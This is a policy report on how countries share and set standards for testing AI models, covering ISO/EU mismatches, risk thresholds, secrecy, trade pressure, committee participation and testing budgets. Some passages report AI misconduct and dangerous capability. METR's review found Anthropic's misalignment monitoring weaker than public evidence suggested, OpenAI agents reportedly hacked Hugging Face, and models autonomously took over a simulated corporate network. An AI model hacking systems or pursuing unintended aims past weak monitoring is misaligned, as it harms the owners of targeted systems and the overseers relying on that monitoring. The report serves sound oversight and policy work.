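European standards bodies developed EN 18286 because the Commission found that the goals and definitions of the international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, did not match those of the EU's AI Act. These bodies prefer international standards and can adopt them in full under an agreement between CEN and ISO. A supplier with customers in Brussels and Singapore may now have to satisfy both standards. Better drafting could hardly have prevented the mismatch, since ISO and IEC published 42001 before the EU had finished the Act.

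Test methods are easier to share than management systems because they depend less on legal definitions. A developer could run one well-documented hacking test and use the results in its report to the AI Office, describe the method in its Californian safety framework, and give the results to an Indian ministry that had no power to demand them. A technical standard for such tests would help. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) observes that outside assessors structure their research differently, partly because no technical standards exist for evaluating frontier capabilities.

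Gilbert + Tobin argue that international standards let countries keep their own laws while companies demonstrate compliance in a form that regulators elsewhere understand. This is plausible for evidence of compliance, but even a perfect standard would not give the Indian ministry a power that its parliament had withheld. Nor would it let an assessor from Nairobi do the work of a European notified body without the agreement that Article 39 requires.

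### Differences in how much risk is acceptable

Two governments can agree that a test is sound and still disagree about what to do with the result. Under China's TC260-003, a service could give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and pass. The hospital in the earlier example wanted no more than one dangerous answer in 1,000. These limits aren't directly comparable, since an answer can be politically unacceptable in Beijing without endangering anyone's health. But even if both authorities counted failures the same way, each would still have to decide how many to allow.

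The same disagreement can arise under a single set of rules. Suppose two developers each find that their model gives useful help with 3% of the steps in a simulated attack on a power grid. One developer has set its limit at 2% and withholds its model, while the other has set its limit at 5% and releases its model. Both could comply with the EU code if each had justified its limit and safety margin, although the AI Office could challenge the weaker justification.

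Dias adds that countries may want assurance for different purposes. One may mainly want to know whether a product works well enough to be worth buying, another whether it could cause serious harm. A country with few doctors has good reason to accept more errors from a medical chatbot than a country where patients can easily see a doctor. The country's own patients bear the risk and receive the benefit.

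This defence is much weaker for a model that can break into computers, because the victims may live in a country that never accepted the risk. Uuk reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, made a similar point after OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, saying that such incidents are often international. The case for a common limit is therefore stronger for cyberattack capability than for errors in medical advice, but governments would have to negotiate that limit. A standard could make the negotiation easier by requiring laboratories to report the score and its margin of error separately from any verdict. Each government could then apply its own limit and see how far it was from the others.

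### Secrecy and the METR review

Testing whether a model can help build a weapon requires questions about weapons and an answer key, and some of that material is classified. A chemist without clearance may be unable to tell whether the model's answer is correct, and a government that confirmed a correct answer would reveal classified information. The EU code therefore allows proxy evaluations, which test similar but unclassified knowledge. These are easier to share across borders, but a model that does badly on the proxy might still do well on the real task.

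Developers have secrets too, including their training methods and the weak points in their safeguards. Outside evaluators working under the code must follow strict security and confidentiality rules, and signatories pass their reports to the AI Office only as far as confidentiality allows. The code does protect evaluators who test models after release. A developer generally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days, though it can ask for longer in exceptional cases, for instance if publication would itself increase the risk.

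A review METR published on 20 October 2026 shows how much can depend on unpublished material. METR examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but it attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

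METR had also seen examples that were withheld from the public version, which led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A regulator in Nairobi or Delhi who had read only the public evidence would therefore have viewed the monitoring too favourably. The regulator can learn from METR's review that the withheld evidence was worse, but can't inspect the examples or judge how much worse, so accepting the correction requires trusting METR.

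The conclusion is also valid only for a short time. If the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough to do great harm, a more capable model would need a new assessment. A foreign government that used the July finding for a later model would be relying on a reason that might no longer apply.

A standard could remove some of this difficulty. It could set out who may see sensitive results and how to store them. It could also require reviewers to state whether the withheld evidence would change a reader's conclusion, and in which direction. This would reveal far less than the evidence itself. But a standard could not force the United States to show classified tests to China, or even to Kenya, so the countries with the least access would still have to rely on summaries.

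### Commercial interest and trade pressure

A developer that already runs a benchmark has a reason to want regulators to adopt it. So does a government whose institute wrote the benchmark, since its companies would face lower costs and its laboratories would have more experience with the test. Such motives don't make a test bad, and the American drafts that shaped the Network's guidance contain sensible advice, whatever interest the US had in promoting them. But a country that had no part in writing a method may reasonably ask whether it suits anyone besides those who wrote it.

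Governments can also use trade to resist foreign requirements. Dias reports that the AI Act's duties for companies based overseas have met strong diplomatic backlash, including threats of tariffs. One of the clearest recent threats concerned a different law, the Digital Markets Act, which regulates competition between large platforms. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) describes how the EU announced a fine of €890 million on Google under that law, and President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". A fine under the AI Act could draw a similar threat.

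It is also hard to show that pressure has changed the AI Act. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* mentions lobbying by American and European technology companies and concerns raised by Washington. Virkkunen denied that the Commission was backing down and blamed the delay on missing standards. Both explanations could be partly true, but the missed deadlines are documented. The EU also began enforcing its rules on general-purpose models on schedule. If American pressure had been decisive, those would have been the obvious rules to postpone, since they apply directly to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

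Dias argues that poorer countries have more to fear because most lack the economic power to withstand a comparable response, especially if they depend on foreign aid. She writes that "it is not hard to imagine" such a response if they copied the EU's requirements, but this is conjecture, and she gives no example of a developing country that faced such a threat over AI testing.

The closest evidence comes from taxes on digital services. India abolished its 6% levy on online advertising from April 2025, while it was trying to avoid new American tariffs. Canada, a much richer country, dropped its digital services tax that June, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Dias's worry is credible because both governments gave up digital policies under trade pressure. A testing rule might provoke a milder reaction, though, because unlike a tax it doesn't take money directly from foreign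 companies.

The fear of retaliation may be justified even though there is no known case about AI testing. As Dias notes, most developing countries have no AI-specific law, so foreign governments have little to threaten retaliation over. If officials decide against proposing a test because they expect retaliation, they may leave no public record of it. Texts or minutes of trade negotiations would be better evidence if they showed a country promising not to require tests or access to models.

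Basing a rule on an international standard would give a small country a better legal defence, at least for AI inside physical products, but would not stop a larger country from threatening tariffs or cutting aid. A cheaper precaution might be to use evidence that developers already produce for the EU. One of Dias's interviewees said that the companies in the Global South that carry out assurance mostly have international clients, and that rules such as the AI Act drive their interest. A ministry in Nairobi buying a chatbot could ask for the documents its developer prepared for the EU. This would add little to the developer's costs, so larger countries would have less reason to retaliate.

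### What rivals can still share

Rival governments can agree on how to calculate a margin of error without agreeing on values. The EU and the United States disagree sharply about regulation, but both belong to the ten-member Network, whose members agreed on practices for automated evaluations. NIST announced this cooperation and said in the same statement that it intended to advocate for American interests.

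China is outside the Network, so the Network's work is weaker evidence that the strongest rivals can cooperate. Still, the Chinese side has some interest in cooperation. *Let AI Standards Become the "Common Language" of International Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the overseas edition of the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily, describes international cooperation as moving from discussing technology to aligning rules. The commentary makes the idea of sharing test methods respectable in Beijing, though it is not an offer to share them.

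Some Europeans hope countries will agree on more than methods. In a statement carried by the Future of Life Institute, the independent experts who chaired the drafting of the code's safety chapter suggest that it can be a starting point for global standards. The EU is also seeking a global pact on AI through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Uuk reports that the EU hopes an agreement will be easier now that Trump's party has lost both chambers of Congress. Such a pact would have to settle some of the disagreements about law and risk, and would probably take much longer than an agreement on methods.

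Countries can share narrow testing methods without agreeing on what to test or what counts as a pass. A Chinese laboratory checking 1,000 answers for political content and a European one checking the same number for medical errors could both draw their questions at random, have two people grade a sample, record the exact model version and report uncertainty in the same way. Each could then judge whether the other had worked carefully, even though their questions and pass marks would be completely different.

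Elicitation techniques are harder to share. A technique that brings out a model's full hacking ability makes a safety test more accurate, but it also shows an attacker, or a rival's armed forces, how to get more out of the model. Governments are therefore likely to share rules for scoring and record-keeping well before they share their best elicitation techniques for dangerous capabilities.

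## Who takes part in setting standards

Scoring and record-keeping rules may be the easiest for governments to share. A few committees write most of these rules, and a seat on one doesn't guarantee a country any influence over the text.

### Membership, attendance and influence

Membership is the formal right to take part, such as a vote in SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI. Attendance means sending people to meetings. Influence means changing what ends up in the standard.

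Suppose Uganda's standards body wants ISO/IEC 42119-8, the planned standard for testing chatbots, to cover patients who mix two languages in one message. Uganda has a vote and sends a delegate to the main meeting. But no Ugandan belongs to the working group that writes the draft, so the standards body submits its idea as a comment on a text that others have worked on for a year. The group replies that it has no agreed way to score such messages and leaves the draft unchanged. Uganda's membership and attendance have not given it influence over the text. The group might have answered differently if a Ugandan tester had brought a scoring method to its first calls.

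Zimbabwe has been a voting member of SC 42, and the parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2025), lists it among the countries at its May 2025 meeting in Singapore. Yet none of SC 42's officers in late 2024 came from Zimbabwe. Zimbabwe may still have changed the text of a standard, since a good comment can succeed even if the country that made it holds no office.

In April 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) backed an Indian expert, Srinivas Poosarla, as editor of a possible project on removing personal details from training data. An editor maintains the draft and proposes how to answer each comment, which is a stronger position than having one vote among dozens.

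An organisation can also influence standards without a vote. MLCommons takes part in SC 42 only as a liaison, an outside organisation that may contribute but not vote, yet its benchmarks appear in two of the new testing documents.

### How many countries take part

In September 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI examined seven AI governance initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles and the declaration from Britain's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. It found that seven countries were party to all of them and 118 were party to none. These counts are an imperfect measure of who takes part in setting standards, because none of the initiatives was a standards committee and one came from the G7, which most countries can't join.

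Later initiatives have included more countries. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* reports that 88 countries backed the declaration from the New Delhi summit of February 2026. Only 75 of the UN's 193 members had been party to any of the seven earlier initiatives, so if all 88 countries are UN members, at least 13 of them had been party to none. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 54 states and the EU had joined a group supporting the G7's Hiroshima process on AI. Nobody seems to have repeated the UN body's count, and signing a declaration doesn't give a country a role in writing test methods.

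SC 42's membership has also grown. ISO listed 31 voting and 16 observing members in December 2020. By September 2024 the committee had 39 voting and 26 observing members, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), and ITU put the number of voting members at 48 in 2025.

A public list from around 2024 names 41 voting members, slightly more than the official count at the time. The table sorts these members, and the 17 leadership posts that ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) listed in November 2024, by the World Bank's 2025 income groups. The member list gives only a total for observers, so the table omits their income groups.

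| Income group | Voting members | Leadership posts |
|---|---|---|
| High | 28 | 15 |
| Upper-middle | 6 | 2 |
| Lower-middle | 4 | 0 |
| Low | 3 | 0 |

Low- and middle-income countries (LMICs) had about a third of the votes in SC 42 but only two of the 17 posts. A Chinese expert held one, and a South African held the other on behalf of a partner committee on language and terminology. The World Bank counts roughly 130 LMICs, so about one in ten had a vote, compared with about one in three high-income economies.

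Counting China among the LMICs makes the committee look more balanced than it is. The United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* finds that China has become the most active participant in the two largest standards bodies, and that the number of leadership posts it holds in their technical committees has grown between five- and 17-fold. Rwanda and Uganda are in the same broad income category but have far fewer engineers. China's rise still shows that a country that isn't a traditional leader can gain influence if it invests for long enough.

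Enterprise Singapore announced that SC 42's April 2026 meeting in Singapore would bring together more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts. That is an average of about seven experts per body, though some countries may send one delegate and others a large team. If the committee still had 48 voting members, about a quarter of them probably did not attend.

Attendance varies a lot between meetings. Standards Australia (2025) expected just over 180 experts at the committee meeting it hosted in October 2025. Construction World's *India Hosts ISO-IEC Meet, Pushes for Global AI Standards Leadership* reports over 350 experts from 70 countries at an earlier meeting in New Delhi. Seventy is close to the committee's full membership, so the country count may include members that sent nobody.

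The Network is narrower, and Kenya is the only LMIC among its ten members. Kenya isn't on Research ICT Africa's list of the governments that agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to form such a network, but it had joined by the launch that November. India has its own safety institute but is not a member. Kenya was not on the 2024 list of SC 42's voting members, though it may have joined since. It could therefore help government institutes try out test methods without having a vote on the standards that later draw on them.

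### What keeps countries out

The most obvious barrier is money, though membership fees are probably not the main cost, because ISO scales them to the size of each country's economy. Suppose Kenya sent one expert to two SC 42 meetings a year for the three years that a standard can take. At $4,000 a trip, travel would cost $24,000. If the expert also spent a day a week reading drafts and joining calls, the work would take about 150 more days, which neither ISO nor IEC pays for. A large developer can treat this as a business expense, but a ministry with two AI specialists would lose a tenth of their working time to a single standard.

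ITU reports that civil society groups, small firms and many delegations from the Global South lack the money and time to take part, while staff of the largest technology companies attend for up to 80 hours a week. That figure presumably combines the time of several employees, since one person would have to attend for more than 11 hours every day to reach it. A volunteer who can spare eight hours a week would still have trouble keeping up with such a team.

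Online meetings reduce travel costs but not the time participation takes. They can also put remote delegates at a disadvantage if those attending in person settle difficult passages informally, such as over lunch.

SC 42 drafts its documents in English, which is harder for experts from Laos or Mozambique than for those from Kenya or India, who often work in English. Delegates also have to master the conventions of standards writing. For example, "should" marks a recommendation and "shall" a requirement, so a delegate who overlooks a change from one to the other may not realize that their country has voted for a requirement.

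Weak national committees are probably the hardest barrier to remove. Each national body is meant to have a committee of companies, researchers, officials and consumer groups that studies drafts and agrees on the country's position. If the committee consists of three officials who have never tested a language model, funding a delegate's travel will not help the delegate contribute much. The country may abstain or copy a larger neighbour's comments.

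Richer countries also have shortages of AI expertise. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* argues that most of SC 42's members are general standards organisations without deep technical knowledge of AI. It suggests that government AI institutes advise their national standards bodies and have their own staff nominated to working groups. Kenya could do this with the people who wrote fraud tasks for the Network's exercise on agents, but most LMICs have no such institute.

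### Training and sponsorship

ISO has a committee for developing-country matters, offers training, and sponsors some delegates' travel. It also encourages twinning, in which an experienced national body shares a role with a less experienced one. For example, a Ugandan might co-lead a working group with a German and take over later. Twinning addresses the lack of influence more directly than a travel grant does, because the newcomer helps run the work.

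ITU's long-standing programme, Bridging the Standardization Gap, trains delegates from developing countries to write and defend proposals. ITU also offers fellowships for travel to meetings. ITU's *AI for Good Member States Briefing 2026* (2026) lists training based on standards as still to come in 2026. It also mentions the shared database of AI standards, which had grown to more than 870 documents.

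Governments also run their own schemes. ANSI's *Broad-Based Foundational Training Workshop on International AI Standardization* (2026) is the agenda for a three-day workshop in Singapore for participants from East Asia and the Pacific, and it lists a speaker from the US State Department. The workshop ended on 17 April, three days before SC 42 met in the same city, so trainees could in principle have stayed to observe the committee. Australia has sponsored a two-year project on standards for critical technologies in South-East Asia. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that China has promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, though these are for AI in general, not specifically for standards.

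A country can benefit from all of these, but each sponsor has an interest in teaching its own approach to testing.

There seems to be no public evaluation of whether such training programmes help developing countries change AI standards. The number of people trained would be a poor measure, because it can rise while the same countries keep writing the drafts. An evaluation could instead follow the trainees for several years and count how many join working groups, how many of their comments the groups accept, and how many become editors. It should also check whether they stay in standards work, because companies might well hire the best of them, which would benefit the trainees but not the national committee.

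### Companies on the committees

Critics worry that companies have too much say in writing the standards that will cover their own products. According to *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025), large multinationals supply most participants because they can maintain teams of suitable experts, while NGOs, small firms and academics struggle to keep up. The paper bases this on work from 2019, before the current generation of AI, and gives no count of SC 42's experts by employer. But its explanation still makes sense, and ITU's account of the hours companies put in is consistent with it.

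Company staff also hold senior posts. In May 2025, the chair of SC 42's parent committee worked for Intel. A chair helps decide when a committee has reached consensus, though this is not evidence of misconduct.

A developer could gain from a testing standard by favouring a method that its own software already carries out, opposing a requirement to publish poor results, or supporting so much paperwork that small competitors can't afford to comply. It need not be acting in bad faith, since an engineer who has used one method for years may sincerely think it is the best.

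Companies also influence standards outside committees. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, argue that firms such as Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Baidu set de facto standards that other countries have to follow. "Global Majority" is their term for marginalised countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania. On this view, a fairer SC 42 would only partly help, because a laboratory in Nairobi would still have to test models through whatever interface and record format the developer provided.

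The usual argument for including companies is that they have the expertise. Their engineers know how a model's software cuts off long answers or how a filter changes results, and a committee without them could easily write a test that nobody can run. MLCommons, whose members include companies, encourages experts to join, arguing that "standards are made by those in the room".

This is a good argument for having companies on the committee, but a weaker one for letting them outnumber everyone else. Government institutes also know how to test models, and they have no model to sell. On some questions, other people know more than the companies do. For example, a nurse in Mombasa knows how patients there describe a bad reaction to a drug better than an engineer in California does.

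ISO lists 29 outside organisations in liaison with SC 42, including Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and UNESCO. At least ten of the 29 are European, and none is a regional organisation from Africa, Asia or Latin America.

Excluding company experts would probably make the standards worse. It would be better to publish every expert's employer and pay independent testers, including some from LMICs, for their time. Publishing employers would be cheap and would let readers check whether the worry about company dominance is justified in SC 42. Paying testers would cost more, but without it the people with the most time will still be those whose employers pay them to attend.

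### Multilateral and multistakeholder processes

Governments negotiate and decide in a multilateral process. In a multistakeholder process, companies, researchers and civil society groups also take part. Small states tend to gain from a multilateral process if each government has one vote, because Uganda's vote then counts as much as the United States'. A multistakeholder process tends to benefit organisations with money and specialist staff. It can also benefit civil society groups, particularly those whose own government would never choose them to represent the country.

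Many standards bodies combine national representation with company participation. In ISO, national bodies vote on standards, but the experts who draft them may come from companies. ITU admits companies as well as member governments.

Who takes part affects the agenda. Before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A process limited to governments might therefore spend more on laboratories in developing countries, while one open to other groups might focus more on which dangers those laboratories should test for.

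A process described as "multistakeholder" can still leave out important groups. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a commission that the UN launched to widen access to AI and build trust in it. Its members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and ZTE, but nobody from civil society or universities. Critics objected in an open letter that states and companies should not shape AI governance alone.

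*AI Governance, Interoperability, and Good practices*, a 2024 draft paper by the Internet Governance Forum's Policy Network on AI, found that the UN's plans were unclear about how diverse groups and countries of the Global South would be represented.

### Four forums that promise wider participation

ITU's Open Dialogue on Trustworthy AI Testing, a workshop at its AI for Good summit in Geneva in July 2025, was the only one of these forums devoted to testing. ITU reports that one of the workshop's three groups, on capacity-building, found confusing terminology, unequal access to models, and large regional differences in institutions' ability to test. The group also saw a gap between testing AI for a particular use and testing it in real conditions.

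The group on standards wanted discussions before formal drafting begins and technical reports that map existing standards. Its topics included test environments, data and reproducibility. The third group, on institutions, concluded that ways of sharing information were inadequate and that international organisations should avoid duplicating each other's work. ITU lists further dialogue and more technical reports as the agreed next steps, but the list has no deadlines, budget or named authors.

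ITU itself says that some delegations can't afford to attend. In the foreword to the same summit's report, Seizo Onoe, the director of ITU's standards bureau, writes that "All participants' voices are heard". This may well be true, but it only helps the delegations that attend.

The UN Global Dialogue has the widest membership. The General Assembly created it, and every government has an equal seat. *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026) reports more than 4,000 participants and representatives from 170 countries at the first session, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The next session is due in New York in May 2027. The Dialogue is for discussion and can't bind anyone. Stokel-Walker reports that Annalena Baerbock, president of the General Assembly, conceded in the week of the Geneva session that agreement among all 193 UN members is "almost impossible".

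According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Song Haitao, a member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, told delegates at the Dialogue that countries of the Global South commonly lack the capacity to evaluate models, audit their safety and set standards. Song, who heads a research institute in Shanghai, also praised China's efforts to close the gap. A proposed UN fund for AI might eventually pay for some of this capacity, but in July Baerbock considered it too early to discuss amounts.

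The New Delhi summit was the fourth in a series that began at Bletchley Park, and the first in a country of the Global South. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) puts attendance at 300,000, whereas the 2023 summit was a closed event. Research ICT Africa reports that 29 governments signed at Bletchley, 61 in Paris and 88 in New Delhi. The United States refused to sign in Paris but signed in New Delhi, where its representative also said that the country totally rejects global governance of AI. It could sign while holding that position because the declaration is voluntary.

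Research ICT Africa calls the declaration's governance commitments "operationally thin" and regrets that the summit produced no new coalition of middle powers. It also reports that 75% of the signatories came from the Global South and 35% from the Global North. These figures add up to 110%, so at least one must be wrong. On testing, the summit led the companies to promise to evaluate models in more languages. It also led to plans for the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools and benchmarks.

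China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the only one of the four that governments have set up by treaty as a permanent organisation. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. WAICO is outside the UN system, although the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing.

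Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes President Xi Jinping presenting WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South. The official accounts list broad aims, such as making AI beneficial, safe and fair, but don't mention any power over members or any testing programme.

| Forum | Who takes part | Powers | Work on testing by late 2026 |
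|---|---|---|---|
| Open Dialogue | Participants in an ITU workshop | None | Three groups' findings; proposals for technical reports |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members, with companies, researchers and civil society | None over members | Discussion of gaps in capacity |
| New Delhi summit | Over 100 countries, with companies and the public | Voluntary declaration | Company promises on languages; the Trusted AI Commons |
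| WAICO | 29 founding governments | None announced | None announced |

None of these forums writes test methods that laboratories have to follow, so a country could attend all four and still have no influence over ISO/IEC 42119-8. They may be more useful as places to find money and allies. For example, several African governments meeting in New York in 2027 could agree to jointly fund one expert on African languages and have one of their national standards bodies nominate that person to SC 42's working group.

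WAICO could eventually matter more, because a permanent organisation can hire staff and repeat its work each year. None of the founding members named in press reports belongs to the Network. If WAICO developed its own tests without consulting the Network, countries in the two groups might be unable to compare their results. Brazil and India could help prevent this. Brazil is a founding member of WAICO and has adopted the OECD's AI principles. India votes in SC 42 and hosted a summit whose declaration both China and the United States signed.

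## What a country needs to test AI itself

A delegate who has tested chatbots in their own country can contribute more to a standards committee than one who has only read the drafts. But few governments do any testing. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 post on the OECD's AI policy website, counts 11 jurisdictions with a public body that tests general-purpose models.

To run its own tests, a country needs people, computing, access to models, local test data, legal authority and steady funding. It can borrow some of these much more easily than others.

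| Part | What it is for | What a country can borrow |
|---|---|---|
| People | Designing tests, running them, grading answers and interpreting scores | Engineers and statisticians, but rarely people who know local languages and services |
| Computing | Running open models, judge models and simulated tools | Nearly all of it, through cloud services |
| Access to models | Testing the exact version in use, sometimes with its safeguards off | Open models; developers decide about the rest |
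| Local test data | Matching the test to the country's languages, laws and risks | Methods and templates, but not the local content |
| Legal authority | Demanding information, requiring tests and acting on failures | None, though a contract can do part of the job |
| Steady funding | Keeping staff and repeating tests after updates | Grants, usually for a few years |

### People, computing and access

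A skilled team is probably the hardest part to build. Dias lists machine learning, coding and statistics as the skills for technical tests, and adds social science, law and knowledge of the field where the system will be used. A team testing the hospital chatbot would need at least an engineer, a statistician, a pharmacist and graders for each language.

The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the institute's testing team as the biggest of any government-backed AI body. Data protection authorities in small island states have one to five technical staff, according to *The real test of AI governance isn't in Brussels* by Shareef, a former technology minister of the Maldives. Shareef concludes that countries this small will never be able to audit a frontier model without help.

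Training more people helps only if they stay, and Dias notes that skilled professionals often emigrate for better pay. AI Safety Asia, a regional organisation, has trained Indonesian officials in sessions of two or four days. Courses this short might prepare officials to question a supplier, but not to run a test.

Access to computing looks even more unequal. Dias cites estimates from 2025 that the United States had 75% of the world's clusters of GPUs (the chips that run most AI models) and China had 15%. Only 33 countries had data centres able to train or run AI.

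This matters less for testing than for building models. When a laboratory tests a closed model, the model runs on the developer's computers, and the laboratory needs only an internet connection and money for the fees. To test an open model, it can rent GPUs. Dias found that GPU prices on Google's cloud service in December 2025 ranged from about $500 a month for the weakest to $64,000 for the strongest. She estimates that testing medium to large models takes at least four to eight GPUs. Her estimate is only a rough guide to what a safety test needs, because it draws on MLPerf Training, which measures how fast computers train models.

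Having GPUs in the country doesn't guarantee that testers can use them. India's Press Information Bureau reports that a government programme, the IndiaAI Mission, has made 38,000 GPUs available at affordable rates, against an initial target of 10,000. But Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) finds that over 85% of the programme's computing subsidy has gone to building Indian generative models.

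Open models are the easiest to access. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in 2026 that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A country can therefore study fairly recent hacking abilities on its own. AISI cautions that this result does not predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so the gap could widen again.

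Even the American testing centre relies on voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI to test closed models before release. After release, a laboratory in Nairobi can buy the same access as any other customer, but that access only lets it test the model with the public safeguards on.

### Local test data

A laboratory can use an existing method to make local test data, but people who know the country have to supply the content. Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian civil society group, started from two of MLCommons' safety frameworks and brought together Hindi speakers, including social workers, journalists, researchers and members of affected communities. Dias reports that they adapted existing prompts and wrote new ones, producing about 1,000 on hate speech and sex-related crimes. People reviewed and translated every prompt.

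A Kenyan group could follow the same procedure, but it would need its own list of slurs and coded phrases. The work is slow, as the adaptation of the BBQ bias test for India also showed, and it can be done for only some of the languages that need it. At a meeting in New Delhi in February 2026, Chenai Chair of the Masakhane African Language Hub said Africa had over 2,000 documented languages and that Masakhane was working on 50.

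### Budgets

Dias puts the initial allocations for AI trust and safety at roughly $2 million in India and $7 million in Brazil. She compares these with 2025 allocations of $82 million for the American AI safety institute, $65 million for the British one, $51 million for the EU's and $36.5 million for Canada's.

These figures are rough. The American one comes from a budget request to Congress and the others from a paper published in October 2024, so they are a better guide to planned spending than to actual spending. Salaries are lower in India, so $2 million buys more testing there, but probably not enough to close the whole gap with the British figure, which is more than 30 times as large.

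A budget can also change after a laboratory has hired its staff. When India approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, it planned to spend about ₹10,372 crore over five years (a crore is ten million). The government budgeted ₹2,000 crore for 2025–26, cut this to ₹800 crore during the year, and budgeted ₹1,000 crore for 2026–27. Together with the ₹19 crore spent in 2024–25, the last two amounts come to less than a fifth of the five-year total.

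It is unclear how much of this money goes to testing. Raman Jit Singh Chima of the digital rights group Access Now told ThePrint that the budget did not show what India had spent on its AI Safety Institute. According to the government magazine New India Samachar (2026), the institute connects universities, companies and government bodies in a hub-and-spoke arrangement. Some of the cost may therefore appear in the universities' own budgets.

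### The falling price of running a test

In 2022, an early large evaluation, Stanford University's HELM project (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), tested 30 models in 42 scenarios, measuring qualities such as accuracy, bias and toxicity. The tests took over 17 million queries and 12 billion tokens. Stanford paid $38,001 in fees for closed models and used about 19,500 GPU-hours to run the open ones. A laboratory with eight GPUs would have had to run them day and night for more than three months.

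Prices have fallen steeply since. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, fees of $38,001 would drop to about $2,900 after one year and $225 after two. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell faster, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later, a 750-fold drop. Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of solving problems fell about 24-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and only threefold on another.

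A testing laboratory won't save this much, because Epoch's estimate tracks the price of matching an older model's performance. A regulator usually wants to test the newest model, at whatever price the developer charges. Tests have also become longer. HELM's queries averaged about 700 tokens each, while a single hacking test of an AI agent can now use tens of millions.

### A budget for a safety test in five languages

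Suppose the Nairobi laboratory wants to test the hospital chatbot in English, Kiswahili, Kikuyu, Luo and Somali. It translates its 1,000 English prompts into the other four languages and runs every prompt five times, producing 25,000 answers. A judge model grades all of them, and two people independently grade the answers from one of the five runs.

| Item | Assumption | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
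| Fees for the chatbot | 1,000 tokens per answer, $10 per million tokens | 25 million tokens | $250 |
| Fees for the judge model | 2,000 tokens per answer, same price | 50 million tokens | $500 |
| Translation | 9 minutes per prompt, including a second person's check, at $10 an hour | 600 hours | $6,000 |
| Human grading | 2 graders, 3 minutes per answer, at $10 an hour | 500 hours | $5,000 |
| Engineering and statistics | $25 an hour | 200 hours | $5,000 |
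| **Total** | | | **$16,750** |

The working times and pay are guesses, since there seem to be no published figures for the human labor in such tests. The token price is deliberately high. In the UK institute's latest hacking tests, described below, one of OpenAI's best models cost about $2.30 per million tokens, though the average price may be lower for an agent that repeatedly rereads the same text than for a chatbot that writes new answers.

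Translation and grading account for about two-thirds of the budget, and model fees for less than 5%. Labor would remain the larger expense even if the guesses about pay and model prices were well off. If translators and graders earned $3 an hour, their work would still cost more than four times as much as the fees. If they earned $10 an hour, model prices would have to rise almost 15-fold for the fees to match the cost of their work.

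Computing is not the obstacle either. If the chatbot ran on an open model, a rented server processing 1,000 tokens a second would finish its 25 million tokens in about seven hours. Even at the highest hourly price Dias found, the rental would cost around $600.

Testing a second chatbot with the same prompts would require no new translation, so it would cost $5,750 plus a little engineering. After an update to the first chatbot, the laboratory could have the judge model grade every answer and its two graders check only 100 in each language. The checking would take 50 hours, and the retest would cost $1,250, including $750 in model fees. Twelve monthly retests would cost $15,000, almost as much as the original test, so a one-off grant would soon run out.

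It is reasonable to rely on the judge model only if the first round shows that it grades well in Kikuyu and Somali. In the Network's exercises, judge models and human graders disagreed on nearly 19% of answers in Japanese, which has far more digital text than either language. If the Kenyan results were similar, people would have to keep grading the answers to every prompt. The budget also leaves out rent, management, and counselling for graders who read hundreds of messages about abuse or suicide.

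### The cost of a frontier cyber test

Tests of hacking ability are the opposite, because building one network for them can cost much more than running the test on it many times. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models took control of it without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

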